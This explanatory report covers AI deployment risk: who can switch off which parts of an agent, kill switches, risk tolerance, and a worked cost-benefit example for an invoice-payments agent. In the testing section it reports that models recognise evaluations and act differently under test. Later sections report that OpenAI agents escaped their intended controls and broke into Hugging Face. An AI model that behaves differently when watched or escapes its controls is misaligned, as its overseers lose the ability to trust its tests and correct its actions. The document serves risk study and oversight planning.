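# Cost-benefit analysis, shutdown and contingency planning for risk-tolerant AI deployments

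## How AI systems are deployed and where they can be stopped

An organisation deploys an AI system when it gives the system real work, such as answering customers, writing software or paying bills. Many organisations do this knowing that the technology will sometimes fail in ways they cannot predict, because they expect the gains to exceed the losses. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what happens once a failure has started. Cost-benefit analysis, shutdown and contingency planning all therefore depend on what people can switch off when a live system does something nobody intended, and on who can switch it off.

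The answer depends on the parts of the deployment and on who holds each part. Usually several companies do.

### The parts of a deployment

An AI system is built around a model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer is the organisation that sets these weights by training the model. The weights produce output only when a computer loads them and runs an input through them. Engineers call this inference, and for a large model it takes racks of specialised chips. Ending inference on one set of machines stops the model there but does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

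Most customers never handle a model's weights. They send text over the internet to an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The API checks the customer's account and passes the request to a machine running the model, so it is a natural place to block a customer or withdraw a model.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts and other software, often over many steps. An ordinary program surrounds the model. The program sends the model instructions and the latest information, carries out whatever action the reply requests, then sends the model the result and prompts it for the next action. In a typical agent of this kind, the model only returns text. The program can act on the world because it has tools and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. Without the credentials, the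 same model can still run but can do very little.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), operators of agents usually rent a model through a vendor's API, which avoids the cost of hosting one and gives them immediate access to the strongest models. In this arrangement, the operator controls the instructions, the tools and the machine that runs the agent's program, but every call to the model passes through the vendor and leaves a record tied to an account.

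### Who controls what: a payments agent

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks them against orders in the accounting system, and instructs the bank to pay. The company wrote the agent's program and instructions, another firm developed the model, and a cloud host runs it. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to work. One morning the agent starts paying some invoices twice.

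| Party | What it controls | What it can switch off | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, their updates and its own API | The deployer's account with it, or the model for all its API customers | The agent's program, its bank credential |
| Cloud host | The machines that run the model, and often those that run the agent | Those machines, or the deployer's cloud account | The bank's systems, copies of the model on other hosts |
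| Deployer | The agent's program, instructions, tools and credentials | The agent, any one of its tools, its access to the bank | The model as other customers use it |

The deployer has the best way to stop the agent's payments, which is to cancel its credential at the bank. The agent may keep reading invoices and writing payment instructions, but no new instruction will get through. The developer could cut off the company's access to the model, which would prevent new decisions, but payments already in the program's queue would still go out. The developer would also have to know that something was wrong, and a duplicate payment looks to it like any other request for text.

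None of these switches can recover money that has already been transferred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. A bank transfer leaves that environment within seconds, so the company would have to ask its bank and suppliers to help recover the money.

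On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies a model developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or what customers send. If the payments agent used a model through Bedrock, the model's developer could not see the agent go wrong and would probably need Amazon's cooperation to stop it.

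Other types of deployment divide the controls differently. Microsoft tells its customers that responsibility for security generally rests with whoever performs a given task, and that the division depends on the type of deployment. If the company had bought a finished payments agent as an online service, the seller would hold most of the controls in the table's last row. If it had downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own servers, the developer would hold none. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for restricting models after release, excludes open-weight models because the restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. Deployers can also lose track of copies. AWS offers its customers a way to block the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 across all their cloud accounts, but warns that the block does not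 cover versions that someone has imported separately or runs directly on a rented server.

Real AI agents often involve several parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a financial-compliance application in which one agent analyses employee data and another fetches documents for it. An outside firm supplies the model, and the enterprise writes the control logic and an add-on that adapts the model to its work. The application also uses a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. A fault in any of these components can change what the agents do, and the enterprise can switch off only its connection to the components it does not own.

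### Why testing does not find every failure

Testing the agent thoroughly before it handles any money would find many faults, but it would also miss some, so the company can't rely on it to avoid all this. O'Brien and colleagues had listed most of the reasons testing misses faults by 2023, before agents were common.

Testers can only try the uses they think of. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer, after a long safe period, raises the number of requests customers can make per hour but doesn't change the model, which had passed its tests. Agents that users had built for themselves, and that used to stall a few minutes into each hour, suddenly work. Startups sell them to the public, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

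A new tool can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the payments agent passed its tests when it could only read supplier records, and the finance department later lets it edit them to save time on address changes. The agent can now change the account a supplier is paid into, which no earlier test covered.

Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that have each passed evaluation can still fail together, through feedback loops or errors that spread from one to the next. For example, a supplier's billing agent might resend every invoice it has listed as unpaid under a new reference number, and a company's payments agent might treat each new number as a new invoice. Both agents work as tested, but the company pays twice. Bengio and colleagues want deployers to test such combinations, which is sound advice, though a company can rarely borrow its suppliers' agents to do so. They add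 that an agent that keeps information between sessions may drift away from the behaviour its owner approved. If a clerk once approved an odd invoice, the payments agent may store that approval as a rule.

Updates can also change how a deployed system behaves, even when the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the drop to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, each affecting a different share of the traffic on its own schedule. The weights and the API were unaffected, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem. The drop in quality did no great damage, but a harmful change could reach users the same way.

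The least familiar reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that testers use a model's behaviour in a simulated situation to predict what it would do in a real one, and that this prediction can become unreliable if the model recognises the simulation and acts on that knowledge.

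Models are good at telling evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to say which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested always did best. Anthropic has since released successors to the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6.

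Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured an ability that the models may not use at work. They do cite some evidence that test awareness matters, from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with it and the models' safety-relevant behaviour shifted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 remarked on being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) much more often during such tests than in production. Tests that imitated production use narrowed the gap, bringing all three of the study's measures of awareness within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. A company that tests its payments agent on round sums from made-up suppliers should expect a larger gap than that.

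### Why there is no single button

Some failures will therefore show up only in live use, and someone will have to stop them there. People often imagine doing this with a kill switch that shuts down a whole system. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". He contrasts this with a factory, where one big switch shuts off all the machines.

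Powerful AI systems are hard to stop partly because they run across many computers, with no single plug to pull, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three different kinds of chip, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In September 2025 it had to fix a fault in how it routed requests. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the original fix to 4 September and its completion to 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock. A repair needs more care than a shutdown, so those two weeks are weak evidence of how fast Anthropic could withdraw a model in an emergency. But an emergency stop would also have to reach all three services, two of which are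 run by other companies.

Divided ownership also makes AI systems hard to stop. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes possible stops at many levels, from a chip's power supply to a data centre's network connections. Each level has its own owner, who may be neither the developer of the technology nor the company using it. The stops range from narrow to very broad, and broader ones disrupt more bystanders. Anyone ordering a stop has to find out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them. Someone then has to check that the stop worked.

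That takes time even when everyone is willing, and they may not be. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes what tends to happen after an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data: the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the team that built the application blames the limits of the model. CoSAI proposes naming exactly one accountable party for each component in advance. A quick response seems unlikely without some arrangement like this, because nobody has all the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that the people who use a system know best how a failure would harm them, but may not know about weaknesses that others further up the supply chain have already found.

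Stopping an AI system is not always hard. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tells Hall that doing it on a global scale would be almost impossible, but that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because somebody can unplug a cable. The payments agent is a local case. Its deployer has something close to an off button, as long as the deployer knows where the agent runs and which credentials it holds.

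### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Engineers knew most of this well before 2026, when events made it a public concern. In June Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US government directive, and that summer OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested making kill switches mandatory. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when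 its use would be justified.

Vermeer thinks that companies would have reason not to use a kill switch, even in a simple case where building one is trivial, because shutting down a working system would lose them money and weaken their position against competitors.

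## What it means for an organisation to tolerate high risk

A company that leaves a faulty system running to protect its revenue and a company that installs an unproven system to save money might both call themselves risk-tolerant. Risk tolerance is roughly the amount of loss or failure an organisation will accept in pursuit of a goal, but people use the phrase for several attitudes that call for different precautions.

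### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies whose guidance many companies follow, defines risk appetite as the broad amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its mission. It defines risk tolerance more narrowly, as the acceptable variation in performance around a particular objective. NC State's *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, a university summary of COSO's advice, describes risk capacity as how much risk the organisation is able to handle. An organisation chooses its appetite and tolerances, but its capacity depends on its resources.

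Suppose the company with the payments agent could lose $5 million before it failed to pay wages, which is its capacity. Its directors will accept up to $200,000 a year in losses from the agent, which is their appetite. The finance department aims to pay 99.5% of invoices correctly and on time but accepts 99% in a bad month, which is a tolerance in COSO's sense.

The company can breach one of these limits without breaching the others. If the agent pays 3% of invoices a day late in March, the department has breached its tolerance, but the company has lost almost nothing. If the agent handles 10,000 invoices in April and gets only one wrong, by sending $1 million to a stranger, its 99.99% accuracy is well within tolerance, but the company has lost as much as its risk appetite allows in five years. A $6 million mistake would leave the accuracy unchanged and put the company out of business. The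 percentage of correct payments is therefore a poor guide to what the company stands to lose, unless something such as a cap on each payment limits the size of a mistake.

Other bodies use the words differently. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its widely used AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This is closer to what COSO calls risk appetite. NIST adapted the definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management, but left out a useful qualification. ISO's definition concerns the risk that remains after the organisation has done what it intends to do to reduce it. On that definition, a company can have a high risk tolerance and still spend heavily on safeguards.

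In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance but expects organisations to set their own where laws and industry rules leave them room. It warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste resources needed for the worst ones. But where severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk. NIST is now revising the framework.

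NIST also points out that being unable to measure an AI system's risk does not show whether the risk is high or low. This makes it harder to set a tolerance, because the directors have to compare a precise figure, $200,000, with a guess about how a new agent will fail.

### Small failures, ruin and harm to others

None of these definitions separates the kinds of risk an organisation might accept. "Risk-tolerant" can mean accepting frequent small failures, a small chance of ruin, or harm to other people. An organisation may tolerate one of these and be strict about the others.

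Frequent small failures are the easiest to manage because they tend to average out. If the payments agent misreads one invoice in 200 and the mistakes are small, the company loses about the same amount each month. It can measure that loss, budget for it, and learn from the mistakes.

A company can't count on later gains to offset a risk of ruin, because it won't collect them if it goes bankrupt. A company that takes a 1% chance of bankruptcy every year for 20 years has about an 18% chance of going bankrupt at some point. In the other 82% of cases it survives and may conclude that it was safe all along, but a record without failures is weak evidence about rare disasters unless it is very long.

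Third-party harm falls on people or organisations that did not choose the deployment, rather than on the organisation taking the risk. If the payments agent stops paying a small supplier for two months, the supplier may go bankrupt over a sum the company would hardly notice, so the company's capacity for loss is no guide to the supplier's. Compensation can help, but only if the company finds out whom it has harmed, can afford to pay them, and has done damage that money can repair. A company can reasonably accept a high risk of losing its own money, but it is much harder to justify imposing that risk on others.

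### Google's error budgets

Google deliberately accepts frequent small failures, and has worked out in detail how many. Its approach to running large online services is called site reliability engineering. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that each further step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and that it slows the release of new features. Users often don't notice the improvement, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. In its example of a service with revenue of $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

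Google therefore sets each service a target, called a service level objective, and treats the gap between the target and 100% as an error budget that the team may spend. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, works through the arithmetic for an imaginary game service with a 99.9% target:

- Error budget: 100% − 99.9% = 0.1% of requests
- Requests in four weeks: 1,000,000
- Permitted failures: 0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000

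If more than 1,000 requests fail in four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident causes more than 200 failures, a fifth of the budget, the team must hold a formal review and give top priority to fixing the root cause. Halting changes is sensible because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

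Exceeding the budget stops new releases, but players can go on playing the game. The budget exists largely to settle an argument inside the company. Developers, whose managers judge them on speed, want to release more, while reliability engineers want to release less, and Google found that the outcome could depend on who negotiated better. Now both sides accept a monitoring system's count of failures. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch, and even then the company may not apply the rule strictly. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that if an outage uses up a month's budget in a day, freezing releases for a month may not be acceptable in practice, and recommends at least slowing them drastically.

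Google budgets for many small failures but tolerates hardly any leaks of private data. Its engineers describe an application that stores people's contacts. It might sometimes fail to display a profile picture, or it might show one user's private contacts to another. Either could count as one error, but in the second case the engineers would consider it right to take the entire service down while they dealt with the problem.

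The company with the payments agent could borrow this method, but it would have to change how it counts errors. Google mostly counts failed requests, which software can usually detect. A payment to the wrong account goes through normally, so the monitoring system would record it as a success. Someone would have to check a sample of payments against the original invoices to estimate how much of the error budget the agent had used.

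### The US defence department

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, accepts risks of a different order. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 commits it to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). According to its secretary, Pete Hegseth, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" for whether a model behaves as people intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was prepared to deploy models that sometimes behave otherwise. But he did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement between policies, so he may have been thinking partly of coordination within the department.

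The rest of the strategy suggests a high tolerance on either reading. Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and evaluation among the areas where it must remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any non-statutory requirement. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

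Hegseth's argument is strongest for weapons and battlefield software, because a military that adopts them too slowly might lose a war. Losing a war is a form of ruin, and avoiding it could justify accepting many smaller failures. But he does not estimate the risk of losing a war through delay or the risk of those failures. He also applies the same measures of speed to office tools, including a chatbot service for three million staff, although installing these a few months later is unlikely to decide a war.

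The department's rules also require it to be able to stop its AI systems. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "governable". This commits the department to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. Because some deployed systems may still behave in unintended ways, the department must also be able to disengage or deactivate them.

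The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies these principles to weapons. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

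The directive is narrower than officials sometimes suggest. It does not require a human operator to be "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities, although one official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, an operator always has been. It provides for weapons that select and engage targets themselves while an operator supervises, and it exempts some of them from its most senior level of review. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and everything that is not a weapon, so it does not cover an AI agent that helps to plan a campaign.

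Some of these rules are less secure than others. Hegseth's January strategy neither names nor expressly repeals the governable principle or the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. The new board's power to waive requirements appears to cover both the principle and the directive, because they are department policy and not statute. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The board could not waive those rules if the bill passed in that form.

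The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, added a requirement that AI for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Deactivating the system would be one such action, but the definition does not mention it, so this standard is looser than the 2020 principle.

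The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The January 2023 version was still the latest in July, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covered the order. Anyone relying on the directive's wording after the September deadline may need to check for a newer version. The controllability requirement comes from the president and does not depend on the directive.

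Trump's memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that government personnel depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The department therefore wants to be able to shut systems down without letting its suppliers do so freely. Without this restriction, a supplier could cut the military off in the middle of an operation. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model may need permission before it can disable it.

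Much of the risk falls on people outside the department. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because of outdated data, at a time when the military was using AI to help identify targets. It is unclear what part AI played in the strike, if any. When Hegseth compares the risk of moving too slowly with the risk of imperfect alignment, he does not separate the department's own losses from those of civilians, who have no say in how fast it adopts AI.

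### Rocket launches

American law draws that line explicitly for commercial rockets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches under regulations called Part 450, which limit the danger to the public but do not require a mission to succeed. A company may therefore lose as many of its own rockets as it can afford. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch.

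Part 450 also has a test for how severe a failure would be. The operator estimates how many casualties a foreseeable failure would cause on average if it happened, however unlikely it is. If the estimate is above 0.001 for people outside the areas the operator controls, the operator needs either a flight safety system, which aborts the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, or a record of reliability that satisfies the FAA. A large new rocket carries a lot of fuel and has no such record, so in practice it needs a flight safety system even if its operator predicts that it will probably work.

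SpaceX tested these rules on 20 April 2023, when it launched its Starship rocket for the first time, from the coast of Texas. The company was prepared to lose the rocket, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had put the chance of reaching orbit at about 50%. According to SpaceX's later account, leaking propellant caused fires that cut the flight computer's connection to most of the booster's engines, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble. The automatic flight safety system issued the destruct command and fired its explosives, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by Musk's estimate, before it broke up.

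Nobody was hurt. The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, away from people, which probably did more to protect the public than the explosives did. The FAA still listed 63 corrective actions when it closed its investigation in September 2023, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX reported that it had strengthened and requalified that system. Starship did not fly again until November.

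SpaceX could accept losing the rocket as part of learning how to build a better one, but it could not accept the slow destruct system, because other people's safety might depend on it the next time. The engines also tore up the concrete launch pad, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service found that a cloud of pulverised concrete had drifted about six and a half miles.

### Frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced AI models describe their tolerance for risk much less exactly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promises that before it releases a model whose capabilities it rates as "High", it will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The framework gives no probability that would count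 as sufficient, so an outsider cannot check this promise the way the FAA can check a casualty estimate. In fairness, nobody has a method for AI as good as the ones rocket engineers use to calculate where debris will fall.

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include acknowledging the change publicly, but its tolerance for harm to others still depends partly on what its competitors do. Hegseth's case for speed rests on a similar concern about rivals. Under Part 450, by contrast, a launch company's limit on public casualties stays the same even if another company flies recklessly.

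A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep a model for internal use only. This reduces some third-party harm, since criminals cannot sign up to use the model. It does less to prevent harm from the model's own actions, because an agent that escapes its developer's controls can reach outsiders whether or not the model is public. OpenAI agents caused this kind of harm when they escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face.

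## Weighing the costs and benefits of a deployment

An organisation that knows how much risk it will accept still has to decide whether a particular deployment is worth it, usually through cost-benefit analysis. It estimates what it would gain and lose from each option and picks the one with the best balance. With AI, some of these estimates concern failures that nobody has seen yet, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the method as largely untested for the most advanced models. The method is still useful, mostly because it requires people to write down their assumptions, which others can then check.

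### The steps of the analysis

The organisation starts by listing its options. It can deploy the system fully, deploy it narrowly by limiting its users, tasks or permissions, wait until it knows more, or not deploy it at all. OpenAI took the narrow option in September 2026 with the cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. One cost of this option is lost legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

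The next step is to estimate the benefits relative to what would happen without the deployment. If clerks pay the invoices now, the benefit of a payments agent is how much better or more cheaply it does the job than they do. The hours it saves count only if the company finds another use for them or stops paying for them.

Running costs include the model, the staff who supervise it and the safeguards, which can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot by type of work. OpenAI had also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. A company that uses a model to pay invoices needs far less than this, but it will still have to pay for supervision.

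The organisation then lists the ways the system could fail and estimates how likely each failure is, how large the loss would be and who would bear it. Breaking an estimate into parts can often improve it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) does this for the misuse of AI to attack computers or make biological weapons. For each method of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a success. The same formula works for a payments agent's routine mistakes. If the agent handles a million invoices a year, misdirects one in 10,000 and loses $500 each time, the company should expect to lose $50,000 a year. Rare failures are harder to estimate because there are few past cases to count.

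### The payments agent over one year

The sums in this example are invented, and they suit a much larger company than one that a $5 million loss would ruin. Suppose the payments agent now works for a supermarket group with thousands of suppliers. It pays their invoices, and it can also edit records in a billing system that the suppliers use for all their customers. The group considers three possible results for the year, each compared with leaving the work to its clerks:

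- **No serious fault (90%).** The group gains $5 million after running costs.
- **A minor fault (8%).** The agent pays a large batch of invoices twice, and the group loses $10 million in clean-up costs and money it cannot recover.
- **A severe fault (2%).** The agent corrupts the billing system, and for weeks the suppliers cannot collect money from any of their customers. The losses come to $200 million.

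To find the expected result, the group multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds them up:

(90% × $5m) − (8% × $10m) − (2% × $200m) = $4.5m − $0.8m − $4.0m = **−$0.3m**

The expected loss from failures is $4.8 million a year, slightly more than the expected gain of $4.5 million, so on these figures the group should not deploy the agent in this form. Most groups that tried the agent would still think it a success, because they would gain $5 million in nine years out of ten, even though the average result is a loss of $0.3 million a year. The figures assume that nobody stops the agent early. Stopping it early would reduce the losses.

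The other options may do better. Suppose the narrow deployment lets the agent pay invoices but leaves the billing system to the clerks. The gain drops to $3 million, because the group still needs some clerks, but the worst fault can only delay payments, which would cost $40 million. Or suppose the group waits six months and spends $0.5 million on testing that halves the yearly chance of each fault. It then runs the agent for only half the year, so it gets half the gain and a quarter of the original risk.

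| Option | No serious fault | Minor fault | Severe fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 90% × $5m | 8% × −$10m | 2% × −$200m | −$0.3m |
| Deploy narrowly | 90% × $3m | 8% × −$10m | 2% × −$40m | +$1.1m |
| Wait six months and test | 97.5% × $2.5m | 2% × −$10m | 0.5% × −$200m | +$0.7m after testing costs |
| Do not deploy | – | – | – | $0 |

The narrow deployment is the better choice because it cuts the severe loss by four-fifths but the gain by only two-fifths. Using the agent less would not have this effect. If the group tried the agent on a fifth of its suppliers and every figure shrank to a fifth, the group would still expect to lose money, though less.

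### Losses that fall on other people

In the severe case, the suppliers lose the $200 million. If the group counts only its own money, it leaves that loss out and gets a different answer:

(90% × $5m) − (8% × $10m) = $4.5m − $0.8m = **+$3.7m**

The agent is as dangerous as before, but the group no longer counts $4 million a year in expected losses to its suppliers. This omission need not be cynical, since a finance department works from the company's own accounts, which don't include other people's losses.

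Liability law can correct this by making the group pay for the harm it causes, but the group still comes out ahead unless it expects to pay at least $185 million of the $200 million, or 92.5%. Some suppliers will not sue. Others may be unable to prove that the agent caused their losses, or may have signed contracts that limit what the group owes them.

Bankruptcy limits liability further. If the group is worth $60 million, its owners can lose no more than that, however much a court awards. Their expected result is $3.7 million minus 2% of $60 million, or $2.5 million. Even owners who expect to lose in court therefore have a financial reason to deploy.

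American courts are now considering how much AI developers should pay. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he considers a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the safeguards it has strengthened since.

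Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta counts it among "80 known incidents". OpenAI's reply may not help it much here, since a problem is easier to foresee when every major lab knows about it. If the court sides with Bonta, developers will find it harder to justify leaving such attacks out of their estimates.

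Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away profits removes some of the reward for running a risk, but the profits may be far smaller than the harm. The supermarket group would need 40 good years to make $200 million from its agent.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the risks of ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). A company is generally negligent only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it may have to pay even if it was careful. A deployer that faces strict liability should therefore budget for the failures its precautions won't prevent.

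Insurance can cover what a bankrupt company could not pay, provided that the policy covers harm to others. If the 2% estimate is right, covering the severe fault would cost an insurer $4 million a year on average, and the insurer would charge more than that to meet its own expenses. At a premium of $5 million, the group's expected result would still be a loss of $1.3 million, but the suppliers would get their money, and the group would pay for the risk to them every year. The group could also compare the premium with its own estimate of the risk. An insurer that offered the same cover for $3 million would presumably believe that the chance of a severe fault was below 1.5%.

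### When the probabilities are guesses

The obvious objection is that the 2% is made up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the lack of reliable estimates as the main obstacle to setting numerical limits on AI risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, we know little about why AI systems fail, and the worst failures may be ones no one has thought of.

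The group can reply by using a range instead of a single figure. If it thinks the chance of a severe fault is between 0.5% and 5%, full deployment could be worth from +$2.8 million to −$6.5 million a year. Such a wide range shows that the group does not know whether full deployment is a good idea, which the single figure of −$0.3 million hid.

The group can also work out the break-even value, the probability at which its decision would change. Full deployment breaks even when the chance of a severe fault is about 1.85%, and narrow deployment when it is about 4.6%. Full deployment beats narrow deployment only if the chance is below about 1.1%. The group can therefore use these thresholds without knowing the exact probability. Unless it has good reason to think the chance is below 1.1%, it should deploy narrowly or not at all.

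Experience will improve the estimate, but only slowly. Suppose the group thinks the yearly chance of a severe fault is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, an average of 2%. A year without a severe fault is slightly more likely if the true figure is 1%, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the estimate falls to 1.99%. After ten such years it is still 1.90%, above the break-even value for full deployment. A severe fault in the first year would raise it from 2% to 2.5%. If the developer updates the model, some of the earlier record may no longer apply.

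Near misses are more useful because they are more common. A clerk who catches the agent about to overwrite a thousand billing records learns of a problem that years of operation without incident might not reveal. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason.

The people who estimate the risk often want the deployment to go ahead, and can choose figures that permit it. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and giving each of them only one part of the problem. One might estimate how often the agent will make a bad edit, and another how often the billing system will accept it, so that neither can easily steer the overall estimate. If an organisation decides in advance how much risk it will accept, the limit is harder to move later, but people have more reason to distort the estimate.

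Ranges of estimates don't account for failures missing from the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, and proposes that people systematically imagine disasters and work out how each would unfold before quantifying them. This should make the list longer, but it will still be incomplete. A deployment that is barely worthwhile when only the listed failures are counted is probably not worthwhile, since any failure the group missed would make the result worse.

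### When an average hides ruin

Averages can mislead even when the probabilities are right. Suppose a good year brought in $6 million instead of $5 million. Full deployment would then gain $0.6 million a year on average, and a group that looked only at the average would go ahead. Each year it would run a 2% chance of causing a $200 million loss with only $60 million to pay for it.

The usual remedy is a loss limit. Before comparing averages, the group rules out any option whose worst plausible loss is more than it could pay. With $60 million, it can consider the narrow deployment but not the full one. It also has to reject the six-month wait, despite its positive average, because the tests make a $200 million loss less likely but no smaller. To meet the limit, the group has to restrict what the agent can do, for example by removing its permission to edit the billing system or having the bank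 cap its daily payments.

Some regulators build an aversion to large disasters into their limits. Koessler and colleagues give the Dutch nuclear industry as an example. Its limit for an accident that kills ten people is a chance of one in 100,000 a year. The limit for an accident that kills 100 people is a hundredth of that, though a tenth would be enough if regulators cared only about the average number of deaths.

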